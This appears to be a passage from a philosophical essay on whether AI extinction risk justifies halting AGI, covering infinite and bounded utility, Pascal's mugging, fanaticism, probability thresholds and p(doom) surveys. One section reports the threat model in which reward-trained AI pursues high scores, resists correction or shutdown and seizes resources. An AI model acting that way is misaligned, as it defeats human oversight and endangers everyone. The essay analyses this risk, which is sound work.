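U(A, B; Z) = (u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z)).

Let Z be extinction, A life as it is, and B a world that AGI has greatly improved. If life as it is has a utility of 0, the improved world 100 and extinction −1,000, then

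U(A, B; Z) = 1,000 / 1,100 ≈ 0.91.

Life as it is would then be as good as a gamble with a 91% chance of the improved world and a 9% chance of extinction. If extinction were a thousand times worse, at −1,000,000, the ratio would rise to 0.9999 and the acceptable risk would fall to 1 in 10,000. If extinction were infinitely bad, the ratio would be 1 and the acceptable risk would be zero. Bartha defines the infinite case by a person's preferences between gambles, so he does not have to multiply by infinity.

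Extinction now scores 0 and every outcome in which humanity survives scores 1. The expected score of an option is therefore the probability of survival. With invented probabilities, the three options compare like this:

| Option | Chance of extinction | Expected utility if extinction is −∞ | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build AGI | 10% | −∞ | 0.90 |
| Toss a coin | 5.5% | −∞ | 0.945 |
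| Halt | 1% | −∞ | 0.99 |

In Bartha's example, a highwayman is robbing a man named Alex, who assigns being murdered a utility of minus infinity. If the robber is vicious, cooperating will get Alex killed, while running will get him killed only if the robber is fit enough to catch him. Both choices have an expected utility of minus infinity, but on Bartha's method Alex should run, because running gives him a better chance of living.

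### The price of refusing every risk

Bartha's method makes the second premise coherent, but it has a serious drawback. It drops standard decision theory's axiom of continuity, while keeping the others. Hájek and Jackson explain this axiom with an imaginary dial that sets the chance of extinction in a gamble that otherwise leads to a world without disease. As someone turns the risk down, the gamble should at some point become as good as life today. For a person to whom extinction is infinitely bad, the gamble stays worse than life today until the dial reaches exactly zero.

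Bartha and DesRoches later developed a similar rule, lexical utility, as a version of the precautionary principle, which calls for action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. The rule ranks options by their probability of catastrophe and considers other benefits only to break exact ties. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, applies it to the Large Hadron Collider. He thinks Rössler's argument about black holes was almost certainly mistaken but should still have raised people's estimates of the danger very slightly. Under the lexical rule, CERN should then have abandoned the collider, regardless of the scientific benefits.

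The rule also has strange consequences for disasters short of extinction. Someone who gives absolute priority to avoiding extinction must choose a war that is certain to kill 99% of humanity over a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone, provided the war's survivors are sure to recover.

Bartha and DesRoches defend lexical utility partly on practical grounds, arguing that when nobody can state the probabilities and utilities precisely, a simple rule may lead to better decisions than trying to calculate exactly. Stefánsson accepts that this may be true in some important cases. But applying the rule still requires judging which option has the lower total probability of extinction, and the rule supports a halt only if halting does.

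Bartha's account also changes what it means to call extinction infinitely bad. He says that to call salvation infinitely valuable is just to report that one would accept any gamble that might lead to it, whereas Pascal treats that infinite value as a reason to accept the gamble. Bartha concludes that Pascal's argument would have "no grip whatsoever" on people without those preferences. Likewise, someone who would accept a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction to end all disease does not regard extinction as an infinite loss, and Leben's argument gives that person no reason to start doing so.

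### Could the future be worth infinitely much?

Something in the world might still make the loss infinite. Stefánsson quotes the philosopher John Broome, who thinks nothing can: "We are a finite species living on a finite planet." A defender of the premise could answer that humanity might leave the planet and survive forever. But the philosopher David Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that our descendants could only ever reach a finite region of space, so it is unclear whether they could create infinite value.

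Even an infinite future wouldn't help Leben much. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) point out in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that if the future contains infinite value, many theories on which we should care about it seem to imply that no option is better than any other. This is the same tie that Hájek describes, but it has a different cause.

### Counting the lives at stake

Finite estimates of the loss depend on whose lives count. A person-affecting view counts only people who exist now, so extinction would be the loss of about 8 billion lives. An impersonal view also counts the future people who would never be born. Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) drew attention to the size of that loss, and the future that extinction would destroy is central to Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020).

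In a later article, Bostrom gave an estimate that he considered conservative. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be

(10⁹ people × 10⁹ years) / 100 years = 10¹⁶ lives.

On this basis, lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. The estimates are much larger if people settle other planets. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) gives 10⁵² as an example of how many people the future could contain.

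These figures describe how many people could live if nothing went wrong. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that they are misleading because humanity would still face all the other dangers after escaping one. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six.

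Thorstad recalculated several well-known estimates with a constant background risk:

| Scenario | Future lives with no background risk | With 20% risk per century | With 1% risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, 1 billion people (Bostrom) | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| Earth, 10 billion people (MacAskill) | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| Solar System (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ |
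| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |

With a 20% risk per century, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives shrink to 4 billion, half the number of people alive today. The figures for the Solar System and the Milky Way remain enormous only because Thorstad generously assumes that people have already filled those regions. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and humanity would have practically no chance of surviving that long at this level of risk.

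The reason for the collapse is easy to see in the simplest model, which Thorstad takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a 20% risk per century, the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999. Suppose someone could remove all the risk from this century but none from later ones. Humanity would be certain to get this century and would then have the same prospects as before, so the future would be worth exactly one more century in both cases: five instead of four, or 1,000 instead of 999. Thorstad concludes that people who believe extinction is very likely cannot also assume that preventing it this century has astronomical value.

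### The time of perils

The main reply is that the risk may not stay high. According to what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, humanity is passing through a dangerous period in which its technology has outgrown its ability to control that technology. If humanity survives, the risk will drop to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for three centuries and 0.01% after that. Humanity has a 51% chance of surviving those three centuries, and by Thorstad's formula the future is worth about 5,100 centuries, compared with four if the risk stayed at 20%.

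Even a modest degree of belief in this story makes a large difference. Someone who gave it a probability of 1%, and otherwise expected a constant 20% risk, would value the future at

(0.01 × 5,100) + (0.99 × 4) ≈ 55 centuries.

Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported, and the result is sensitive to its details. If the dangerous period lasted 20 centuries instead of three, the future would be worth about 120 centuries, not 5,100. On the other side, *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

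Danger from AI could fit the hypothesis. If the hard part is building the first superintelligent systems without losing control of them, the risk might not recur every century. But the hypothesis also requires later systems to be safe and other dangers to fall at the same time. Thorstad's critique therefore shows that 10¹⁶ lives is not a conservative estimate, but not that the true figure is small.

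Birth rates give another reason for caution. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, too few to replace the population. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if no catastrophe occurs. Thorstad allows that groups with many children or new technology might reverse the decline, but he thinks the evidence for either is weak. The projection is fragile because it covers all of future history, though the assumption that people will always fill the space available is fragile too.

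### Bounded utility

The value of the future might also have a ceiling. If utility is bounded, there is a limit to how good or bad any outcome can be, and each additional billion lives adds less than the one before. Suppose the value of n lives is

n / (n + 10 billion).

Eight billion lives are then worth 0.44, and 10¹⁶ lives are worth just under 1. Losing 10¹⁶ lives would be about 2.25 times as bad as losing 8 billion, whereas by a simple count it would be more than a million times as bad.

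Philosophers disagree about whether utility has a limit. A limit prevents infinities from arising, but someone has to decide where to set it, and near the limit the deaths of billions barely change utility. *Evaluating the Infinite* presents a mathematical technique for comparing options whose expected values are infinite, which weakens one common argument for a limit.

### How much the size of the loss matters

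Pascal's mugging works without infinity, and Hájek and Jackson explain why Pascal's own argument could too. Pascal needs to persuade only a finite number of people, so a finite reward large enough to persuade the person who gives God's existence the lowest positive probability would also persuade the others. In the same way, a large enough finite loss would justify halting or slowing AI research for everyone who sees any risk at all.

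Whether extinction is such a loss depends on the estimate. Suppose AGI would save a billion lives if it went well, and would otherwise cause extinction. If L is the number of lives that extinction would cost and p is its probability, the expected loss and gain are equal when

p × L = (1 − p) × 10⁹.

If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, building AGI is worthwhile as long as the risk of extinction is below 1 in 9. Adding 40 billion future people, Thorstad's figure for a population of 10 billion and a 20% background risk, lowers the limit to 1 in 49. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, the limit falls to about 1 in 10 million, and almost anyone who takes the danger seriously would have to oppose building AGI.

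The version of Leben's premise that requires the fewest assumptions counts extinction as the loss of 8 billion lives, since this needs no forecast and no view about people who do not yet exist. A loss of 10¹⁶ lives is defensible only to someone who gives real weight to a long and safe future. The infinite version can still be defended as a refusal to accept any added risk of extinction for any benefit, but few people would maintain that refusal if the risk were one in a trillion.

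## When is a probability too small to count?

With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to 10 million expected deaths. A plausibility threshold like Leben's could rule out such a chance, but he doesn't say what the threshold should be. Other writers have proposed figures, all of which have awkward consequences. Having no threshold is awkward too, as the story that gave Pascal's mugging its name shows.

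### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, introduced the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if he doesn't get it, to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill a vast but finite number of people. To write the number, Yudkowsky uses up-arrow notation, in which each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

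3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

3↑↑3 = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987

3↑↑↑3 = a tower of exponents, all of them threes, 7,625,597,484,987 layers tall

The mugger threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

Bigger threats are less believable, but the stakes grow faster than belief shrinks. Yudkowsky assumes a mathematical form of Occam's razor in which a hypothesis becomes half as probable for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. An enormous number can have a very short description, so naming one costs the mugger little credibility. Suppose a listener gives the smallest threat a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and divides that by 1,000 for each extra arrow:

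| People threatened | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3↑3 = 27 | 10⁻²⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 3↑↑3 ≈ 7.6 × 10¹² | 10⁻²³ | 7.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 10⁻²⁶ | still a tower trillions of layers tall |

Adding a second arrow, which turns 3↑3 into 3↑↑3, makes the threat 1,000 times less probable but 282 billion times larger. Adding a third makes the threat so large that no probability anyone could write out in decimals would be small enough to compensate.

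In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value the next day. Pascal gives him about a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value, Pascal doubts that the man has so much money and trusts him even less, so the larger offer does not yet persuade him.

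The mugger then claims magical powers that let him deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days. The expected gain is

(10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸) − 1 = 99 happy days,

and Pascal hands over the wallet. He went wrong, perhaps, in giving one probability for promises of every size, since the mugger could then choose the size. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* does without the magic. Its mugger wants a free pint, and relies on the minute chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's long-term future.

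Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay the mugger, and said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than do so. A person can dismiss the mugger, but he worried that an AI built to maximise expected utility would not.

The reply that the mugger might just as easily kill people after getting the money works only if the two possibilities cancel exactly, because with stakes this large any remaining difference decides the matter. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging describes another reply, which is to assign anyone roughly a 1 in 10ⁿ chance of having power over 10ⁿ people. A mugger who raises his threat from 10²⁰ people to 10³⁰ then becomes 10¹⁰ times less believable, so the larger threat gives no more reason to pay him. Yudkowsky had considered a similar penalty on hypotheses that require a lot of computation. He called it a hack, and asked whether it would also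 oblige him to believe that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop.

### A chain of trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the difficulty does not depend on muggers or magic numbers. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. This looks like an excellent trade. So does the next, which again multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, and within an hour the person has made 50,000 trades.

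| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

The person almost certainly dies that night. Yet each trade multiplied the person's expected years of life by 9.99, so someone who maximises expected years would have accepted them all.

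Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if it supports the whole chain. On a reckless theory, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite payoff is large enough to make the long shot better. Other philosophers call nearly the same view fanaticism. On a *timid* theory, the person may stop somewhere, so at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a slight drop in probability. The only other option is a *non-transitive* theory, on which A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Each ticket can then be better than the one before it even though the last is not better than the first.

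The same trilemma arises for losses. Someone fanatical about losses would accept a certain disaster, such as the deaths of a billion people, to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently larger one. The finite case against AGI becomes fanatical in this sense if its supporters would keep making it however low the probability of catastrophe fell, by counting more future lives.

Refusing to be fanatical has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone changes the machinery so that a winning ticket usually saves 10,000, but in one winning draw out of a hundred the machine malfunctions and saves only 999. The changed raffle is plainly better. Another improvement raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such improvements, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and saves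 nobody if the machine malfunctions. On a timid theory, the final raffle may be no better than the original, even though every step improved it.

Timidity arises most naturally from a ceiling on utility, which has another odd result. If wonderful events in remote galaxies had already brought the universe close to the ceiling, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value. Fanaticism leads back to Pascal's original wager. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory must rank even a tiny chance of an infinite payoff above any guaranteed finite payoff.

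### Russell on the arguments for fanaticism

The example of the galaxies can be used to argue for fanaticism. If distant events should make no difference to what we do here, then timidity is false, and anyone who accepts transitivity must accept fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that this principle can't be true in general, because it conflicts with the more basic principle that one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of success and a better chance of reaching some.

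Russell's example uses a gamble, W, that creates 2 happy lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Gambles X and Y have the same probabilities but create one fewer life in each case, so they create 1, 3, 7 and so on. W is clearly better than either. If distant events are irrelevant, then W here and W in another galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. Russell then links the results by adding a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus 1. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles. X and Y each keep their original probabilities, but together they always create twice as many lives as W. When W creates 4, for instance, one creates 1 and the other creates 7. So two copies of W are no better than X and Y together, which contradicts the principle that distant events are irrelevant.

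The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has a different argument. Someone who rejects fanaticism can end up preferring a long shot because they are uncertain about life in the ancient Indus Valley, even though they know they would not prefer it whatever they learned about the valley. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism itself. Russell answers that fanatics have the same problem, because they must accept that some endless gambles, built like W, are better than any result they could produce, so learning the result always disappoints.

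Weaker versions of both principles do support fanaticism, but Russell doubts we have good reason to believe them once the general versions have failed. He says he does not know whether fanaticism is true, and finds every consistent view "very strange". A government that halted AI research over a one-in-a-trillion risk would therefore be acting on a principle that nobody has established.

### Ignoring small probabilities

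In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton proposes a simpler way to avoid fanaticism, which is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The mugger then gets nothing. Monton calls the rule Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714.

*Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* compares several proposed thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk he thought reasonable people ignore. Condorcet reasoned similarly and arrived at 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times lower than Buffon's figure, and regards the choice as partly subjective. A 1% chance of extinction exceeds all three thresholds, while a one-in-a-billion chance exceeds only Monton's.

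Any threshold makes the people who use it indifferent to changes below it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that someone who excludes improbable states of the world no longer cares how small the risk is or how bad the outcome would be. Under Buffon's threshold, an engineer would have no reason to make a phone call that cut the chance of extinction from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 20 million.

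People can also get under a threshold by dividing a risk into pieces. A 1% chance of extinction per century is only about 1 in 5 billion per minute, and nobody would ever have to worry about the next minute. A company could do the same with AI. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and each new frontier model has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing extinction. The company could ignore the risk every time, but over 1,000 models the chance of extinction would be

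1 − (1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests adding up the risk over a whole policy before deciding whether to ignore it. The danger on a single 500-mile drive is tiny, but the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100, so it makes sense to wear a seatbelt every time. By the same reasoning, an AI company can't dismiss the risk from its models just because each one's risk is small. But someone still has to decide how much the policy covers. It could be one company's models for a year or everyone's models for a century, and that choice could determine whether the total risk is large enough to count.

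Sometimes every possible result is improbable. In a raffle where each of a million tickets wins a different prize, a player has a one-in-a-million chance of getting any particular prize. A player who ignored chances that small would conclude that the ticket was worthless. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that the case for ignoring small probabilities needs a procedure to separate harmless cases like this from the mugger's. Extinction raises the same problem, since it could happen in many specific ways, each very unlikely.

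Beckstead and Thomas describe a repaired version called tail discounting. It ignores a bad outcome, except to break ties, only if the total chance of anything that bad or worse is below the threshold. It treats very good outcomes the same way. Extinction then counts as a single outcome, however it happens. With a threshold of one in a million, a 1% risk from AI stays in the calculation. Even an added risk of one in a billion would count if the total chance of extinction was already above one in a million. The philosopher Petra Kosonen also thinks that tail discounting leaves extinction in the calculation, according to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*. Beckstead and Thomas reject tail discounting as an extreme form of timidity.

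Whether a tiny probability counts may depend on where it comes from. The chance of 40 heads in a row from a fair coin is about one in a trillion, and anyone can check the calculation. The 1 in 10 quadrillion figure for Bostrom's mugger is a guess that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* separates objective chances from credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world is, and considers the case for rounding down only the credences. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* illustrates how hard such guesses are to use: anyone who takes one-in-a-sextillion chances seriously must also consider whether human extinction might be good because it would allow ecstatically happy, intelligent crabs to evolve.

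An estimate of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe from AI would also be a guess, because nobody has a tested model that could produce it. That doesn't justify rounding it down to zero. Ord and colleagues showed for the collider that the real risk can be much larger than a tiny estimate, because the argument behind the estimate might be mistaken.

### Risks that people already guard against

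Engineers and regulators routinely act on probabilities of about one in a million. Airliners have more than one engine, and pilots practise in simulators for engine failures that most of them will never face. Inspectors check buildings that are very unlikely to collapse. Few people would call these precautions examples of Pascal's mugging.

| Event | Rough probability |
|---|---|
| Dying in a car crash at some point in life | 1 in 100 |
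| A jet engine failing in an hour of flight | 1 in 400,000 |
| An engine failure causing a fatal crash on a given flight | below 1 in a million |
| A given building collapsing in a given year | 1 in a million |
| A "planet killer" asteroid hitting the Earth in a given century | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| Bostrom's mugger keeping his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

Flights and buildings are an imperfect comparison because there are so many of them. With millions of flights a year, a one-in-a-million chance of a crash on each would mean several crashes every year, so an aviation regulator is guarding against accidents that are likely to happen. Asteroids are a closer comparison to AI, because a large impact would be a single disaster for everyone. Governments pay astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids and have tested a way to deflect one. But searching for asteroids requires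 giving up far less than forgoing AGI would, so public support for the search doesn't show that the same probability would justify a halt.

A probability of 1% or more is not too small to count, whether or not it is an accurate estimate of the risk from AI. A 1% chance of extinction is 10,000 times greater than one in a million. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* notes that about 1% of people have red hair, and that we reason about such probabilities all the time. Some estimates are far higher. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

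A one-in-a-billion chance is harder to judge. It is a thousand times smaller than the risks that engineers usually guard against, but it threatens everyone at once. Kent's comparison with nuclear waste lowers the acceptable probability as the number of possible deaths rises, and by that standard one in a billion per year would be far too high. But the expected toll among people now alive is eight deaths, which would justify some spending on safety but not giving up a technology that might save thousands of lives.

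### The chance of making a difference

A high probability of extinction does not by itself answer the charge of Pascal's mugging. In one thought experiment, everyone knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger promises to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think it almost impossible that he can, but he reminds you that the fate of an enormous number of people depends on the coin. When you object that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, he says it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%. But your objection is about the chance that giving him your wallet would change the result, which is still tiny.

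The stranger's reply is no reason to pay. Hell is a likely outcome, but handing over the wallet is extremely unlikely to prevent it, and the decision turns on that second probability. Written as a formula, the relevant number is

P(catastrophe if you do nothing) − P(catastrophe if you act).

For the stranger's offer, this difference is close to zero, even though each of the two probabilities is close to one half. Someone who defends work on AI safety by citing a 10% or 50% chance of extinction must therefore also show that the work has a reasonable chance of changing the result. A reader who works in AI safety made the same point in a comment on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, saying that extinction may be fairly likely while a typical person's influence over it is vanishingly small.

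Supporters of such work answer that an individual's influence, though small, is not comparable to the stranger's. They argue that the future of AI is still unsettled and that most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry compares the work to voting. A voter in a large election may have less than a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it, but the result affects millions of people. The comparison is imperfect because people also vote to keep democracy working, and the chance of casting a deciding vote is much easier to estimate than the chance of preventing extinction.

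The coin story also leaves out the possibility of doing harm. The stranger either fixes the coin or does nothing, but an attempt to make AI safer might make it more dangerous. People who work on AI safety suspect some respected projects of raising the risk and disagree about which ones. Suppose a project has a 3 in 10 million chance of preventing extinction and a 2 in 10 million chance of causing it. On balance it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million, which saves 800 expected lives, but a small error in either estimate could mean it does net harm. The smaller the probabilities, the harder it is to tell whether an act helps at all.

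### Donors, laboratories and governments

The same risk of extinction can be Pascalian for one person and not for another, because some people can reduce it more than others. According to the summary of her paper, Kosonen estimates, conservatively in her view, that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. That would save 80,000 expected lives at $12,500 each. If the benefit is proportional to the money, a donor who gives $1,000 reduces the risk by 1 in 100 billion. Buffon would tell the donor to ignore so small a chance. But if a million donors took his advice, none of the billion dollars would be given, and a reduction in risk that many people would consider worth having would be lost. Dividing a risk among donors therefore creates the same problem as dividing it into minutes.

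Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, has left mathematical research to work on AI safety and is founding an institute for mathematicians who want to do the same. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says that if mathematicians together could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million expected lives. He doesn't show that they can, but people ordinarily act on chances much smaller than 1 in 1,000.

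A laboratory that stops building frontier models removes the risk from its own work, but rivals may take its place, so the total risk may fall by much less. If the rivals are more careless, the total may rise. Governments acting together could stop all the laboratories, and their decision could affect most of the risk. Tsimerman accepts that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than mathematicians could, especially in the short term.

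The figures for the laboratory and the governments below are invented, and assume a 1% risk of extinction:

| Who acts | Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| A donor who gives $1,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 |
| Donors who give $1 billion together | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| A laboratory that removes a hundredth of the risk | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| The mathematicians in Gowers's example | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
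| Governments that remove half of the risk | 1 in 200 | 40 million |

Leben's third premise concerns the chance that AI will destroy humanity, but to support halting research, it should concern the chance that a halt would prevent this. The two chances are almost equal for governments that could enforce a worldwide ban, if the ban created no new dangers. For a single laboratory, the second chance can be much smaller, so a risk of catastrophe that easily passes any reasonable threshold may still give the laboratory only a weak reason to stop on its own.

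## How probable is extinction caused by AI?

Leben argues for his third premise, that AI has a plausible chance of destroying humanity, but doesn't estimate the probability. Thousands of researchers and forecasters have estimated it, and people in the field half-jokingly call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The estimates range from close to 0% to close to 100%, and some computer scientists think none of them should influence policy.

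### Why AI might kill everyone

The argument starts with AI companies' attempts to build superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI on human feedback, joined OpenAI's board in 2026. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry did not slow down. People would have very little chance of competing with or controlling such systems.

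That matters only if the systems' goals differ from ours, and they may. Developers train an AI by rewarding answers that score well, not by writing its goals into it line by line, so it may learn to get high scores instead of learning to help people. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano raised this worry at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026.

A very capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to stop people from changing the goal or switching the system off, even if it did not hate anyone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who once thought it more probable that an AI "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes us out while pursuing something else. Bostrom argues that people are made of useful atoms and depend on many local resources, so an AI that took those resources for its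 own purposes could quickly drive humanity extinct.

Developers might notice the danger in time and stop, but Christiano doubts that they are ready to do so. He thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He also expects companies to find it hard to slow down because their security is too weak to prevent rivals from stealing their work.

People who accept one step of this argument can reject the next. The computer scientist Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and *The Economics of p(doom)* sums up his position as "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". Others think people would regain control or survive without it. Modest disagreements at each step multiply into a very large one, as these invented figures show. Each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened.

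| Step | A worried person | A sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| People build AI capable of taking over | 80% | 50% |
| Its goals conflict seriously with ours | 20% | 5% |
| People fail to stop it | 50% | 10% |
| Everyone dies as a result | 50% | 10% |
| All four | 4% | 0.025% |

The worried person's total is 160 times the sceptic's, although their answers to each question differ by at most a factor of five. Both totals leave out other ways AI could cause extinction. For example, someone might use it to make a deadly pathogen, or armies might give it control of weapons and it might start a war nobody can stop.

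### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that each participant received one of three questions about extinction. The most general asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, and the third asked only about the next 100 years.

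Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

Newspapers usually quoted the 5% median, but the choice of average greatly affects the finite case against AGI. Among 8 billion people, a 5% risk means 400 million expected deaths, while the mean of 16.2% means 1.3 billion. Someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, since expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability. But a few careless answers of 90% would raise the mean noticeably and barely move the median. Both averages also cover more than Leben's premise, because they include outcomes in which AI permanently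 disempowers people but leaves them alive.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey, and other critics suspected that the researchers who answered differed from those who did not. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate its methods.

The choice of respondents can change the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure. People who attend an event about existential risk are probably more worried than most. The slight changes to the question's wording and the great advances in AI since 2023 may also have contributed to the difference.

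*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. One camp of experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that they cannot. Familiarity with safety research partly explained the disagreement. Reading the arguments might make sceptics worry more, but people who already worry may also be more likely to read them.

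### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on surveys in 2022 by making participants argue with one another. Its tournament lasted from June to October and had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The others were experts on AI or on other global dangers. Participants could earn money by persuading others. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give these results for extinction caused by AI before 2100 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*:

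| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', and few people changed their minds after months of argument. The organisers then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that many of their disagreements rested on broader differences in worldview, which facts about AI were unlikely to settle.

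It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters usually do better than subject experts on political questions, but those questions resemble past events much more closely than extinction does.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both intellectual and physical tasks.

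| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

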